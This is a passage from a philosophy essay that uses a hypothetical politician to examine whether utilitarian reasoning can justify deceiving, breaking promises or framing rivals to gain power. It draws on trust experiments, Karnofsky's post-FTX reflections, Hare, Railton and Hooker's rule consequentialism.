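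In the largest study, conducted during the COVID-19 pandemic, Everett and colleagues (2021) recruited 23,929 people in 22 countries and showed them leaders who took different sides in public health dilemmas. Some dilemmas were about instrumental harm, such as whether to give scarce ventilators to younger patients ahead of older ones. Others were about impartial beneficence, such as whether a country should keep its medicine for its own citizens or send it wherever it would do the most good. 17,591 participants said how far they trusted the leaders, and 12,638 voted on which leader should control a sum of money meant for charity, knowing that the leader could keep some of it.

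On both measures, people trusted leaders less if they accepted instrumental harm and more if they endorsed impartial beneficence. So Ruth would gain trust by telling people that strangers' lives matter as much as their neighbours', and lose it by adding that she would sacrifice some people to save others. The experiments measured reactions to brief statements by unfamiliar leaders, so we can't infer from them how much support a well-known minister would lose. The results also give Ruth a reason to hide her fourth premise, and hiding it is easier than giving it up.

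### Doubt about what to maximise

So far the argument has assumed that Ruth knows what she is trying to increase and may be wrong only about how to increase it. Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes, warned against this assumption in September 2022, two months before FTX went bankrupt. He argued that maximising anything is dangerous by default, because it means sacrificing everything else, and some of what we sacrifice may be important in ways we haven't noticed. Effective altruists want to maximise the good, yet they disagree about what it is and can't measure it reliably. Karnofsky thought they mostly avoided the danger, but he credited their good sense and moderation rather than their ideas.

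After FTX collapsed, he wrote that he would keep most of the essay but make its reassuring part much less reassuring. He was now more worried that the movement would attract people who maximise dangerously and encourage them to do so. He wanted someone to argue against "hard-core utilitarianism" on its merits, since he didn't think people would change their values just because he asked. He also admitted that before the collapse he had been growing less cautious himself, partly because people connected with FTX seemed to be succeeding without caution. A naive utilitarian overlooks how her gambles, while they are succeeding, make careful people less careful.

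Uncertainty about what is good matters more as a person gains power. Suppose Ruth measures success in years of life saved and gives no weight to people's freedom to make bad decisions about their health. Patients who dislike her methods can go elsewhere if she runs one clinic, but everyone has to live with this omission if she runs the country. Railton thinks that happiness, knowledge, autonomy, friendship and several other things are good in themselves, but says that any such list can only be tentative. An agent who took that uncertainty seriously would want other people to keep enough power to correct her.

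A utilitarian who is certain that only well-being matters can reject this argument, but she would still have to decide what well-being consists of. She would also need a better reason for her certainty than that it makes the calculation possible.

### A reliable agent whom nobody can catch

Critics of utilitarianism can accept nearly all of this and still object that the reply protects people only when the facts are favourable. In the last row of the table, Ruth approves one bad opportunity in a thousand. Her approval is then right 90% of the time, and she should seize power even when the possible gain is much smaller than the possible loss. If she is also certain that nobody will find out what she did, she loses no trust and sets no precedent. She is now like Hare's archangel, and the prudent utilitarian has no objection left to her deceiving the delegates or framing a rival.

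She would need a long record to know that she was so reliable. To be 95% confident that she approved fewer than one bad opportunity in a thousand, she would need to have rejected about 3,000 bad opportunities without approving any. No politician gets that many chances to seize power, and an observer would have to check each verdict afterwards. So almost anyone who believes she is an archangel believes it on very little evidence.

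This makes the case rare but doesn't answer the objection. If a reliable Ruth frames her rival, he goes to prison for something he didn't do, and it seems odd to say that the only thing wrong with her plan is that most people who try it make mistakes. Hare would reply that our horror at the case comes from an upbringing that prepared us for ordinary cases, and that we can't use an intuition to prove itself sound, so critical thinking has to decide. Anyone who says that Ruth ought to frame the rival must be willing to say the same of every exactly similar case, including one in which he is the rival himself. Hare thinks that a person who does this properly will give equal weight to everyone's preferences and end up agreeing with an act utilitarian.

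A critic can accept that moral judgments have to apply to similar cases and reject the rest of Hare's argument. The rule "Nobody may frame an innocent person" also applies to every similar case, whoever the victim is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether Hare can prove from the meaning of moral words alone that we must weigh all preferences equally. Without that proof, his archangel is just an act utilitarian who never makes mistakes, and the critic has no reason to treat the archangel's verdict as final.

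The objection also applies to a utilitarian whose character is firm. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue against Railton that the problem with a consequentialist friend is not limited to his motives. Juan may act out of love for Linda, but he would live differently if he thought he could not defend his life morally, and they think this condition is itself the problem. Railton had already remarked that many commitments are conditional, for example on the other person's character, and are no less valuable for that. His answer is more convincing for marriage than for politics. Linda may not mind that Juan's devotion depends on a moral view he will probably never revise, but the delegates wanted a promise that would hold even if Ruth came to think that breaking it would make the world better.

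### Using "naive" as an excuse

Utilitarians may also find it too easy to call a calculation naive. If a plan turns out badly, they can say the planner left something out, and if the theory seems to recommend something terrible, they can say a prudent person would have calculated differently. Some critics made this complaint after FTX collapsed, saying that philosophers always blame the person who used the theory and never ask whether the theory makes such people more dangerous.

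The complaint is fair if "naive" only means "having an unwelcome conclusion", but less fair if it has a definite meaning we can apply before we know the result. The politician who broke her word to fund some clinics was naive because of what she left out of her calculation, and she would have been just as naive if the clinics had been a great success. But someone who has honestly counted the risk of error, the precedent and the lost trust, and still finds that breaking a promise would do more good, isn't naive. A utilitarian then has to accept the conclusion or find a specific mistake in the calculation.

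People aren't always biased in favour of breaking rules. Imagine a junior official who has promised to keep her department's business secret and discovers that it is covering up poisoned drinking water. If she tells a journalist, she will lose her job, her friends at work and her idea of herself as a loyal person. She has nothing to gain, so any bias in her judgment probably favours silence. Telling her that humans always invent excuses for breaking rules would be bad advice. Yudkowsky's rule is safer because it covers only cheating to seize power, where the agent benefits from doing what she thinks is her duty.

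Even there, a rule against cheating sometimes does harm. In the calculation above, someone who always refuses to cheat misses ten good opportunities in every thousand. If one of them would have removed a murderous dictator, the loss could be terrible. Prudent utilitarians accept this because they expect the rule to prevent more harm than it causes, but they have to admit that some people will die as a result.

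### Changing the criterion

Brad Hooker's rule consequentialism is more useful to the delegates. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), he argues that an act is wrong if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one that would have the highest expected value if nearly everyone in each new generation absorbed it, taking into account the difficulty of teaching it. This code forbids deceiving and framing people, because people can learn only fairly simple rules and would be terrified if others felt free to do either to them whenever it seemed useful.

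Suppose Ruth lies to the delegates, nobody ever finds out, and she saves thousands of patients. A prudent act utilitarian would say she was reckless to try it but did the right thing, like the doctor whose dangerous drug happened to cure his patient's runny nose. Hooker would say she did the wrong thing, however many patients she saved, because he makes the rules part of the criterion of right action. Her reliability and secrecy can't change that verdict either.

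Hare thought that act and rule utilitarianism need not compete. He pointed out that if rules can be as detailed as we like, they can include every exception that would do good, and the two theories then recommend the same acts. Hooker's theory avoids this result because ordinary people have to be able to learn its rules. A rule with a thousand exceptions would take too much effort to teach, and people would add exceptions of their own.

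Railton rejects rule consequentialism because following the best rules may do great damage when few others follow them. Suppose all Ruth's rivals take secret donations. The best code for everyone probably forbids this, but if she alone obeys it, the man who wants to close the hospitals will win. Railton thinks following the ideal rules "though the heavens fall" is no more plausible than any other fanaticism about rules. Hooker can answer with his exception for disasters, but Ruth would then have to judge for herself whether closing the hospitals counts as a disaster.

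A related objection is that Hooker's theory makes little sense to someone who cares about consequences, because if rules matter for the good they do, it seems strange to keep one when breaking it would do more good. Hooker answers that he defends his theory because he thinks it fits our considered moral convictions better than its rivals do, and explains what those convictions have in common. He says he doesn't start from a duty to maximise the good. Ruth started from that duty, so she can't accept his answer without giving it up.
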